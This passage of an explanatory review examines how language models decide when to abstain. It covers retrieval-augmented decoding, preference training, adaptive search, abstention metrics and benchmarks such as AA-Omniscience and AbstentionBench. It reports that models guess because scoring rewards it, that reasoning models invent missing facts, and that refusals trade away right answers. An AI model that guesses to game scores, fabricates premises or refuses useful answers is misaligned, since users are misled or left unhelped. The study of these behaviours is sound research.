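The paper prints the first formula with H − H₀ instead, as does the version Kim and colleagues published at a 2025 conference. This is almost certainly a misprint, because it would give more weight to a source the more uncertain it left the model. Kim and colleagues explain that a source gets more weight when it adds information, and on their website they call the quantity a "relative entropy reduction". With H₀ − H, r can't exceed 1, so the first two weights never add up to more than 1. As printed, r has no upper limit and the third weight could become negative.

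Suppose the empty prompts have an entropy of 4 nats, a source with the answer reduces this to 0.4, and a source without the answer reduces it only to 3.6. These invented figures give the following weights for the question about the film.

| Who holds the answer | Weight on memory | Weight on text | Weight on the abstention prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model and text | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| Model only | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.18 |
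| Text only | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.18 |
| Neither | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.90 |

In the last row, the system mostly follows the abstention prompt. That prompt allows the model to answer "Unknown" but doesn't require it, so the model may still give a wrong answer instead.

The weights can also shift partway through an answer. In one example, CDA began correctly from memory with "International Bank", then finished with "for Reconstruction and Development" because the irrelevant text contained that phrase. A variant called CDA-M takes 70% of each weight from the previous token, which prevented the error.

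Kim and colleagues tested CDA on equal numbers of all four cases, so at most 75% of responses can be correct answers. They compared it with the abstention prompt alone and with a simpler rule that computes the first token under all three prompts and continues with the prompt that gives the lowest entropy. The percentages below for Llama 3 8B follow from the published scores.

| Question set | Method | Right | Wrong | Declined |
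|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Abstention prompt | 38.4 | 13.5 | 48.1 |
| Natural Questions | Lowest first entropy | 49.0 | 17.1 | 33.9 |
| Natural Questions | CDA-M | 53.2 | 16.6 | 30.3 |
| TriviaQA | Abstention prompt | 45.1 | 13.5 | 41.5 |
| TriviaQA | Lowest first entropy | 57.2 | 16.3 | 26.5 |
| TriviaQA | CDA-M | 60.4 | 13.6 | 26.0 |

On TriviaQA, CDA-M gave 15 more right answers per 100 questions than the abstention prompt, with almost no more wrong ones. On Natural Questions, it gave 15 more right answers and 3 more wrong ones per 100, which is an improvement unless one wrong answer does as much harm as nearly five right answers do good. The simpler rule produced most of the gain in right answers, and for Mistral 7B on TriviaQA it scored higher than CDA-M on the paper's overall measure.

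The test probably overstates how well CDA works. Kim and colleagues kept only questions that the model answered consistently right or never right without a text, and only texts with which its answers were consistently right or never right. Consistent answers tend to have low entropy, so this selection favours a method that relies on entropy. When they gave the model the top result of a real search, CDA's advantage over the abstention prompt on their overall measure shrank from about 16 points to 4 on Natural Questions. On HotpotQA it was only 1 point.

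CDA also uses uncertainty to judge the text. It checks whether the model is more certain after reading the passage, not whether the passage contains the answer. If the passage about John Rzeznik leads the model to name the wrong film with confidence, that text gets as much weight as one that names Mahogany. The empty prompt corrects for the wording of the instructions but not for the effect of a real, irrelevant document, which Soudani and colleagues found can lower uncertainty by itself. So combining uncertainty scores with and without the text does not establish whether the text is relevant.

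### Teaching preferences for each case

Sun and colleagues' method, Divide-Then-Align, starts with models already trained to answer despite irrelevant passages. Two such models declined none of the test questions. The method adds a second round of training in which the model learns which of two responses is better.

The researchers sample several answers without passages to find out whether the model knows the answer, and ask GPT-4o whether the passages contain or directly imply it. They then build pairs of responses for each case. In the example, the pairs would be:

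| Who holds the answer | Preferred | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Model and text | Mahogany | "I don't know" |
| Model only | Mahogany | A wrong film suggested by the text; "I don't know" |
| Text only | Mahogany | A wrong film from misreading the text; a wrong film from memory; "I don't know" |
| Neither | "I don't know" | Any wrong film; Mahogany |

The last entry is surprising because the model learns to avoid even the right answer when neither source supports it. Sun and colleagues worry that rewarding a lucky answer would encourage guessing. But they keep questions that the model sometimes answers correctly and count them as unknown if its success rate is below the threshold, so some of the "lucky" answers are facts that the model recalls on some attempts.

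For the training itself they use direct preference optimization (DPO). In its simplest setting, the loss for a pair is

−ln [p(preferred) / (p(preferred) + p(rejected))]

where p is the probability that the model gives to each response. If the preferred response has a probability of 0.1 and the rejected one 0.3, the loss is 1.39. Raising the preferred response to 0.3 and lowering the other to 0.1 reduces it to 0.29. But so does leaving the preferred response at 0.1 and lowering the other to 0.033, which makes the rejected response rarer without making the good one more common. Sun and colleagues saw this happen, so they add ordinary training on the preferred responses. A third component trains the model to predict which of the four cases a question belongs to.

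After training on 10,000 pairs, Llama 3 8B responded appropriately to 65.5% of 3,000 test questions, either by answering correctly or by declining when neither its memory nor the supplied text had the answer. Its F1 score for declining was 64.7. The test sets kept the natural mix of cases, so these results are more realistic than those from a balanced test, but they show that the model is still far from reliable.

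### Searching only when memory fails

In the designs so far, the text is already in the prompt. A system can instead use the uncertainty of a closed-book answer to decide whether to search at all, which is called adaptive retrieval. *Adaptive Retrieval without Self-Knowledge?* (Moskvoretskii, Lysyuk and colleagues, 2025) compared 35 ways of doing this with Llama 3.1 8B, on 500 questions from each of six datasets. One simple signal is the highest entropy of any token in the closed-book answer. The table shows the percentage of correct answers when the system searches only if that signal is high.

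| Question set | Never search | Always search | Search if uncertain | Searches per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 63.6 | 61.0 | 65.0 | 0.22 |
| Natural Questions | 44.6 | 49.6 | 50.6 | 0.73 |
| SQuAD | 17.6 | 31.2 | 31.2 | 1.00 |
| HotpotQA | 28.6 | 41.0 | 41.4 | 0.99 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 31.8 | 37.4 | 37.6 | 0.95 |
| MuSiQue | 10.6 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 1.00 |

On TriviaQA, always searching did more harm than good. Searching on about one question in five scored 4 points higher than searching every time. On Natural Questions, the gain over always searching was only five questions out of 500, which could be due to chance. On the other sets, the model could answer so few questions from memory that the system searched almost every time.

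More elaborate methods search repeatedly while the model writes. Moskvoretskii and colleagues consider the simple signals about as good even on questions that require several facts, but on 2WikiMultiHopQA the best elaborate method got 45.6% right and the best simple one 38.4%. That elaborate method used nearly six model calls and three searches per question. SeaKR, one of the systems compared, also picks the passage that most reduces the model's uncertainty, which could favour a false passage that sounds certain over a true one that is worded cautiously.

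The comparison measures right answers and searches, not abstention. But a relevance check fits naturally after the search:

1. The model answers closed-book. If its uncertainty is low, the system gives that answer.
2. Otherwise the system searches and checks whether the passages are sufficient. If they are, the model answers from them.
3. If they are not, the system declines.

A model that knows the answer is "Mahogany" gives it at the first step, whatever a search would have found, so the two cases in which the model knows the answer become one. A model that doesn't know the answer gives it at the second step if the search finds the right passage, and declines at the third if the search finds only a passage about John Rzeznik.

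Checking the model's memory first protects remembered answers from irrelevant documents, but it doesn't catch misconceptions the model holds confidently. High uncertainty also doesn't always call for a search, since it may come from an ambiguous question rather than missing knowledge. Ren and colleagues test this distinction.

The sequence also requires either the model or the text to be good enough on its own. The selector from Joren and colleagues adds a sufficiency label to a confidence score, so it can accept an answer when the model and the text are both only fairly good. The two-stage method from Zhou and colleagues also starts by measuring the model's uncertainty without the documents, but it always reads them afterward.

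### When memory and text disagree

Suppose the model would correctly name the film *Mahogany* from memory, but the supplied text names *Topaz*. The designs then aim for different responses. *UniKnow* trains the model to answer "Topaz". Divide-Then-Align counts the passage as lacking the right answer, so it would train the model to prefer "Mahogany" to "Topaz". Adaptive retrieval gives "Mahogany" because it doesn't supply the text when the model is confident. CDA has no rule for this conflict. If the model is equally certain with either source, CDA averages the scores, and a small difference decides the answer.

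The papers also disagree about a model that doesn't know the film. *UniKnow* still has it answer "Topaz", while Divide-Then-Align would have it decline. A model can't learn to decline in this case from a single passage, because a reader who doesn't know the answer can't tell a well-made falsehood from a fact. Sun and colleagues used ordinary Wikipedia passages, in which such falsehoods should be rare, so their results are weak evidence about this case.

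*UniKnow* assumes that every text is true, even though it creates conflicting texts by replacing a right answer with a wrong one. Setiawan made misleading passages in nearly the same way but counted it as a failure when a model repeated them. A model that learned perfectly from *UniKnow* to treat every text as true would therefore fail Setiawan's test every time. Neither scoring method is mistaken, since *UniKnow*'s suits a company whose documents are newer than the model and Setiawan's suits a system that reads the open web.

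Before training, models don't consistently follow text that conflicts with their memory. Llama 3 8B gave the text's answer in 59% of these conflicts, and most of its errors were answers from memory. Such errors were much rarer on questions it couldn't answer correctly without the text. Tests that don't separate these two cases can overstate how often a model follows text that contradicts its memory.

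Some newer methods try to settle conflicts between memory and supplied text while the model writes. *CoCoA* (Khandelwal, Gupta and Agrawal, 2025) adjusts each token according to the model's confidence and the text. *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding* (2026) focuses on questions the model already gets right without a text, and reports that its method keeps those answers while still gaining accuracy from helpful texts. Both address which source to use, so an operator would still need a rule for when to decline.

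Confidence is a weak guide to which source is right, because a model can assign as much confidence to an outdated fact as to a current one. The document's date and origin would often be a better guide, but none of the four designs described here uses them. An operator who knows that the documents are reliable can instruct the model to follow them. Otherwise, it is probably safer to report the disagreement to the user than to choose a source by its entropy score.

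### What each design costs to run

| Design | Access needed | Preparation | Work per question | In a conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *UniKnow* training | Weights | 4,000 examples, labelled for each model | One answer | Text wins |
| CDA | Scores for all possible next tokens | None | Five model passes per token | The source that leaves the model more certain tends to win |
| Divide-Then-Align | Weights | 10,000 pairs, plus GPT-4o to judge passages | One answer | Training favours the right answer |
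| Adaptive retrieval | Token probabilities or several sampled answers | A threshold set on questions with known answers | One or two answers and up to one search | Memory wins if the model is confident |

The two training methods require nearly all of their extra computation at the start, when the researchers must sample several answers to every candidate question to find out what the model knows. After that, the model takes no longer to answer than it did before.

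CDA needs no training, but it adds computation for every token because the model processes the three prompts and two empty ones. For Llama 3 8B, this took 2.4 to 2.75 times as long as ordinary answering from the text. The increase is less than fivefold because only two of the five prompts contain the full text. Companies that sell access to their models rarely reveal the scores for every possible token, so CDA works mainly with open models.

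Adaptive retrieval reduces searches but can add model calls. On Natural Questions, the entropy signal required 1.7 calls and 0.73 searches per question, compared with one of each for a system that always searches. The additional call takes little compute because its prompt contains no documents. The published call counts are too low for signals that compare several sampled answers. They equal one plus the number of searches, so they apparently leave out the samples.

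An operator who can reach a model only through a company's interface can still combine the two checks, using sampled answers or stated confidence to judge memory and prompting the model to judge whether the text is sufficient. It is unclear whether this works better than training. Kim and colleagues found that CDA scored 63.7 on their overall measure on Natural Questions, compared with 61.1 for a model fine-tuned to decline when both sources failed. In *UniKnow*, training on all four cases beat every decoding method tested, but CDA was not among them.

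## How many wrong answers does abstention prevent, and how many right ones does it cost?

Papers usually rank methods by a single score, and the choice of score can determine which method comes first. Suppose two systems get the same 100 questions. System A is the invented example from the opening section, and system B declines less often.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 50 | 62 |
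| Wrong answers | 10 | 18 |
| Declined, would have been right | 10 | 2 |
| Declined, would have been wrong | 30 | 18 |

The next table scores these counts in eight ways. λ is again the number of right answers that one wrong answer cancels.

| Measure | Calculation | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Right answers, out of all questions | 50% | **62%** |
| Truthfulness | Right answers and abstentions, out of all questions | **90%** | 82% |
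| Reliability score | A mixture of the two above | 74 | **78** |
| Selective accuracy | Right answers, out of those given | **83%** | 78% |
| Abstention precision | Abstentions that avoided an error, out of all abstentions | 75% | **90%** |
| Abstention recall | Abstentions that avoided an error, out of all errors the system could have made | **75%** | 50% |
| Score at λ = 1 | Right minus wrong | 40 | **44** |
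| Score at λ = 3 | Right minus three times wrong | **20** | 8 |

Each system comes out ahead four times. B gives 12 more right answers and 8 more wrong ones, so it is better if the harm from one wrong answer is less than the benefit from 1.5 right ones. Only the last two rows take this trade-off into account.

Most of the other measures are easy to game. A system can raise its accuracy by guessing at every question, and it can get perfect truthfulness and perfect recall by never answering. It can get perfect selective accuracy by answering only the question it is most sure of. It can also get high precision by declining only the obvious cases, as B does, but B misses half of its errors.

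The reliability score, which Kim and colleagues use in *UniKnow*, is meant to balance accuracy and truthfulness. It multiplies truthfulness by the share of questions answered and accuracy by the share declined, then adds the two. For system A, that is 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 50 = 74. The formula simplifies to

accuracy + (share answered × share declined).

The second term is largest, at 25 points, when a system declines half of the questions, whichever half that is. Below 50% coverage, replacing an abstention with a wrong answer raises the score. A system with 20 right answers, no wrong ones and 80 abstentions scores 36. If it gives wrong answers to 20 of the questions it had declined, its score rises to 44.

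### Comparing systems at the same coverage

These counts show each system at only one threshold. If a system has a confidence score, researchers can vary the threshold and plot selective accuracy against coverage, which allows a fairer comparison of A, which answers 60 questions, with B, which answers 80. To answer 80, A would have to add 20 of the questions it declined, and it could get only 10 of those right. Its selective accuracy would then be at most 60 out of 80, or 75%, which is below B's 78%, so A's higher selective accuracy in the table comes from answering fewer questions.

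Papers often reduce the curve to the area under it, which gives weight to levels of coverage that no operator would choose. The area also mixes what a model knows with how well it judges its knowledge. A model that gets 80% of questions right but has a confidence score that is pure noise has a flat curve at 80% and an area of 0.80, while a model that gets 40% right and has a perfect confidence score has an area of only about 0.77. A model that writes "I don't know" instead of giving a confidence score provides just one point on the curve.

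### Tests that reward guessing

Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucination persists largely because most tests report only accuracy. With no penalty for errors, guessing is always better than declining to answer. In their thought experiment, a model that never hallucinates and admits when it is unsure would score lower on most leaderboards than a copy that guesses when unsure.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" reviews ten popular tests and finds that nine grade responses as right or wrong, with no credit for abstaining. In the tenth, WildBench, a language model grades responses on a scale of 1 to 10, and "I don't know" may still score lower than a fair answer that contains invented details. Its authors therefore think new tests of hallucination won't help much, because a model that declines more often would still score lower on all the established ones.

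They propose changing the established tests to state the penalty in each question. A question might include an instruction to answer only if more than 75% confident, because a mistake loses 3 points, a right answer earns 1 and "I don't know" earns 0. (The paper gives the penalty at 75% as 2, but its formula, t/(1 − t), where t is the confidence threshold, gives 3.) Some school and university entrance exams have used similar rules. Stating the penalty could let one model adapt to any penalty. Otherwise, developers have to guess how cautious a model should be, and no single model can be best at every penalty. Testers could check whether a model adapts by comparing its right and wrong answers at several thresholds.

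Leading models hardly changed their behavior when Mohamadi and colleagues stated a penalty in the prompt, so at first the new scores would mainly show which models follow the instruction. This is a weak objection to the proposal, because developers would have a reason to train models to follow the instruction.

A more serious problem is that the argument is about incentives and no experiment supports it. The paper shows that guessing raises scores on these tests, but not how much of the guessing in today's models comes from developers trying to do well on them. Training that rewards only right answers teaches a model to guess even if no leaderboard exists, so changing the tests might do less than Kalai and colleagues hope.

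There are also tasks where a failed attempt does little harm. One of the tests Kalai and colleagues would change is SWE-bench, in which models repair software and automatic checks decide whether the repair works. A programmer who runs such checks loses only a few minutes to a bad repair, so a penalty of 3 would discourage attempts worth making. A low stated threshold would solve this, but someone has to choose it. Kalai and colleagues accept that the thresholds will be somewhat arbitrary, and that sorting responses into right, wrong and "I don't know" ignores how bad an error is and whether the model hedged.

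### A test with a penalty

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that penalises errors, run by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. The original version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. Models answer without documents or tools. The prompt tells them that admitting they don't know is better than giving a wrong answer, but it states no penalty.

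The main score is right answers minus wrong answers per 100 questions, which is the scoring rule at λ = 1. The paper also reports a "hallucination rate":

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partly right answers + abstentions).

The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model either answered wrongly or declined. It is easy to confuse with the share of answers that are wrong. System A above gave 10 wrong answers and declined 40 questions, so its hallucination rate is 20% (10 out of 50), while about 17% of its answers (one in six) are wrong.

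The table shows four models from 2025. The wrong answers, the two scores, and the hallucination rate of Claude 4.1 Opus are calculated from the published figures.

| Model | Right (%) | Hallucination rate (%) | Wrong (%) | Score at λ = 1 | Score at λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 39 | 64 | 39 | 0 | −78 |
| GPT-5 (high effort) | 39 | 81 | 49 | −10 | −109 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36 | 49 | 31 | 5 | −58 |
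| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16 | 26 | 22 | −6 | −50 |

Claude 4.5 Haiku answered by far the fewest questions correctly of the four models, but it has the highest score of the four at λ = 3. At λ = 1, Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest score of all 36 models tested. Only three scored above zero, so a program that declined every question would have come fourth. Jackson and colleagues see this as a weakness of their score and suggest that a later version could halve the penalty. But the result is correct at λ = 1, because most of these models gave more wrong answers than right ones.

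The questions are much harder than what most people ask. A program built on GPT-5 wrote them so that only an expert would know the answers, and the researchers tested them on leading models to make sure they were hard enough. The grading is also strict. If the right answer is version "1.5.0" of a program, "1.5" counts as wrong, and a response that admits ignorance but suggests two names counts as an abstention even if one of them is right. The hallucination rate is therefore useful for comparing models, but it doesn't predict how often a chatbot will mislead an ordinary user.

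### Recent models

Hallucination rates on this test fell during 2026, in some cases while accuracy rose. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a rate of 51% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol, with accuracy 4 points higher. *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reports a rate of 54% for the cheaper GPT-6.1 Sol, down from 60%, with accuracy 8 points higher.

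In October 2026, Artificial Analysis introduced version 1.1, with 3,000 questions. It removed questions that had become too easy and added new ones, so it warns against comparing scores directly with those from the first version. On the *AA-Omniscience v1.1* leaderboard at the start of November, Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon with 11%. Later that month, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came second in accuracy to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

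Claude Fable 5.1 has an accuracy of 68%, the highest on the leaderboard, and a score of 46, so it answered 22% of the questions wrongly. Its hallucination rate was therefore about 69%. Gemini 4 Carbon's score of 54 and hallucination rate of 11% imply that it answered about 59% of the questions correctly and 5% wrongly. Per 100 questions, Fable 5.1 gave 9 more right answers than Carbon and 17 more wrong ones. It is the better choice only if a wrong answer does less than about half as much harm as a right one does good.

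A low hallucination rate can also go with low accuracy, because a model that declines every question has a rate of zero. In September 2026, a very small model, MiniCPM5-1B, had the lowest rate on Artificial Analysis' leaderboard for the first version, at 1%. No model scored above 44 at the time, so MiniCPM5-1B can't have answered more than about 45% of the questions correctly, and the true figure is probably far lower. By the same reasoning, Gemini 4 Argon got less than half of the newer questions right, because its score was not among the three highest.

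Developers publish their own hallucination rates, which can differ widely from independent ones. Fortune (2026) compared archived copies of OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra and found that the company had changed the model's reported rate from 4.2% to 2% on launch day. Artificial Analysis's figure for the same model was 51%. Figures this far apart can't be measuring the same thing, and readers need to know the denominator and the questions used to interpret either one.

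Artificial Analysis also includes this test in its general index of model ability, where accuracy counts for 10% and the hallucination rate for 5%. This partly does what Kalai and colleagues ask for, since a widely used ranking now penalises guessing. The size of the penalty depends on the model. Suppose a model gets 60% of the questions right and gives wrong answers to half of the rest. If it answers one more question instead of declining, a wrong answer lowers its score by more than three times as much as a right answer would raise it.

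If a model with Claude Fable 5.1's figures gave a right answer instead of abstaining, its index would fall slightly. Its accuracy would rise, but the same 22 wrong answers would make up a larger share of the questions it didn't get right. Replacing a wrong answer with a right one would still raise the index. The main AA-Omniscience score doesn't have this flaw, because it subtracts wrong answers from right ones.

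### Questions that have no answer

Every question in AA-Omniscience has an answer. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on more than 35,000 questions from 20 datasets, including many that no model could answer properly. Some of these have no known answer, rest on a false premise or depend on opinion. Others ask about events after the model's training or leave out essential information, such as a question that asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram without giving the dog's weight. The researchers also created some incomplete questions by deleting the background information from mathematics and science problems.

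The main measure is recall, here the share of questions calling for abstention on which the model abstained. Recall ranged from nearly perfect on one set of unknowable questions to almost zero on a set of medical questions. Model size made almost no difference, with the 8-billion and 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 models performing about equally well on average.

The most discussed result is that reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering, had lower recall than the ordinary models they were built from. Kirichenko and colleagues compared DeepSeek R1 Distill with Llama 3.3 70B, and s1.1 with Qwen2.5 32B. The reasoning models' recall was 24% lower on average, and it was lower even in mathematics and science, where reasoning training is supposed to help. As the researchers raised s1.1's reasoning limit from 512 to 4,096 tokens, it solved more problems, but its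 recall stayed the same or fell.

Both of these models learned to reason by imitating examples, so they do not show what reinforcement learning does. To study its effect, Kirichenko and colleagues examined Tülu 3, a family of open models with a saved copy from each stage of training. Recall mostly improved during the first two stages, when the model learned from example responses and from preferences between responses. It then fell in the last stage, reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. They suspect that the reward favours definite answers. Kalai and colleagues describe the same incentive, but here it comes from the training itself.

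The reasoning models often expressed doubt in their chain of thought but still gave a definite answer, sometimes after inventing the missing information. Counting those doubts as abstentions raised recall but lowered precision. A system prompt that described when to abstain increased recall in both kinds of model with little loss of precision.

These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and later evidence is mixed. In tests by Ren and colleagues, thinking hurt Qwen3 models in mathematics but helped some of them on knowledge questions. The AA-Omniscience results suggest that the harm is avoidable, at least for factual questions, because Gemini 4 Argon had its 4% rate at high reasoning effort. Varying the reasoning effort of OpenAI's o1 in AbstentionBench also gave mixed results.

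Kirichenko and colleagues concentrate on recall because precision was generally high. But precision, the share of abstentions that are justified, depends on how many unanswerable questions a test contains. Suppose a model declines 60% of unanswerable questions and 5% of answerable ones. If half of the questions are unanswerable, 92% of its abstentions are justified. If only 2% are unanswerable, which may be closer to everyday use, the same model's precision is 20%. The study's automatic judge, a small Llama model, misclassified about 12% of the responses that people checked.

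### What each avoided error costs

An operator can often work out from published results how many right answers a method loses for each wrong answer it prevents. This ratio is also the break-even penalty, so abstention improves the score if λ, the penalty for a wrong answer, is higher. The baseline for comparison is random abstention, which loses four right answers for each error it prevents if the model gets 80% of questions right, and one if it gets 50% right.

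The table gives the ratios for four methods from earlier sections.

| Method | Right if it must answer (%) | Right answers lost per error prevented | The same, declining at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o offered an option to abstain, SimpleQA | 64 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| Semantic entropy with Llama 2, TriviaQA | 84 | 1.5 | 5.4 |
| Second Guess, four small models | 60 | 0.45 | 1.5 |
| Corrective RAG's document grader, PopQA | 54 | 0.35 | 1.2 |

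GPT-4o's own choices of when to abstain were only slightly better than random, whereas semantic entropy did far better than random with Llama 2 on TriviaQA. Both lost the same number of right answers for each wrong one they prevented, because Llama 2 made few errors on TriviaQA, so it would have answered most of the questions a filter could remove correctly. As models improve, abstention therefore tends to lose more right answers for each error it prevents, unless the models' confidence signals improve as well.

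Whether preventing wrong answers is worth losing some right ones depends on the user. Someone trying to remember the title of a film can check a suggestion in seconds, so a wrong one does almost no harm and a refusal is just unhelpful. The dog's owner may act on a wrong dose without checking it, and can phone a vet if the model declines. Errors do the most harm when the user can't recognise them and can't undo the consequences.

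The basic scoring rule gives a refusal a value of zero, but a refusal can be worth more or less than that. If its value is v, where a right answer is worth 1, the threshold becomes (λ + v) / (1 + λ), as it did with the bonus for declining in the opening section. At λ = 3, the threshold is 0.75 when v = 0. If declining leaves the user with a tedious search, so that v = −0.5, the threshold falls to 0.625. If the system can instead pass the question to a search program or a person, and this is worth 0.5 on average, the threshold rises to 0.875.

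Jackson and colleagues suggest that models with little knowledge but a low hallucination rate may suit systems that can search. If a search found the right answer to half of the questions for which a model gave neither a right nor a wrong answer, and the system declined the rest, then on their 2025 figures Claude 4.5 Haiku would go from 16% right to 47%, and GPT-5 from 39% to 45%. Haiku would also give 22 wrong answers per 100 questions, compared with 49 for GPT-5, because GPT-5 guessed on most of the questions that a search could have answered.
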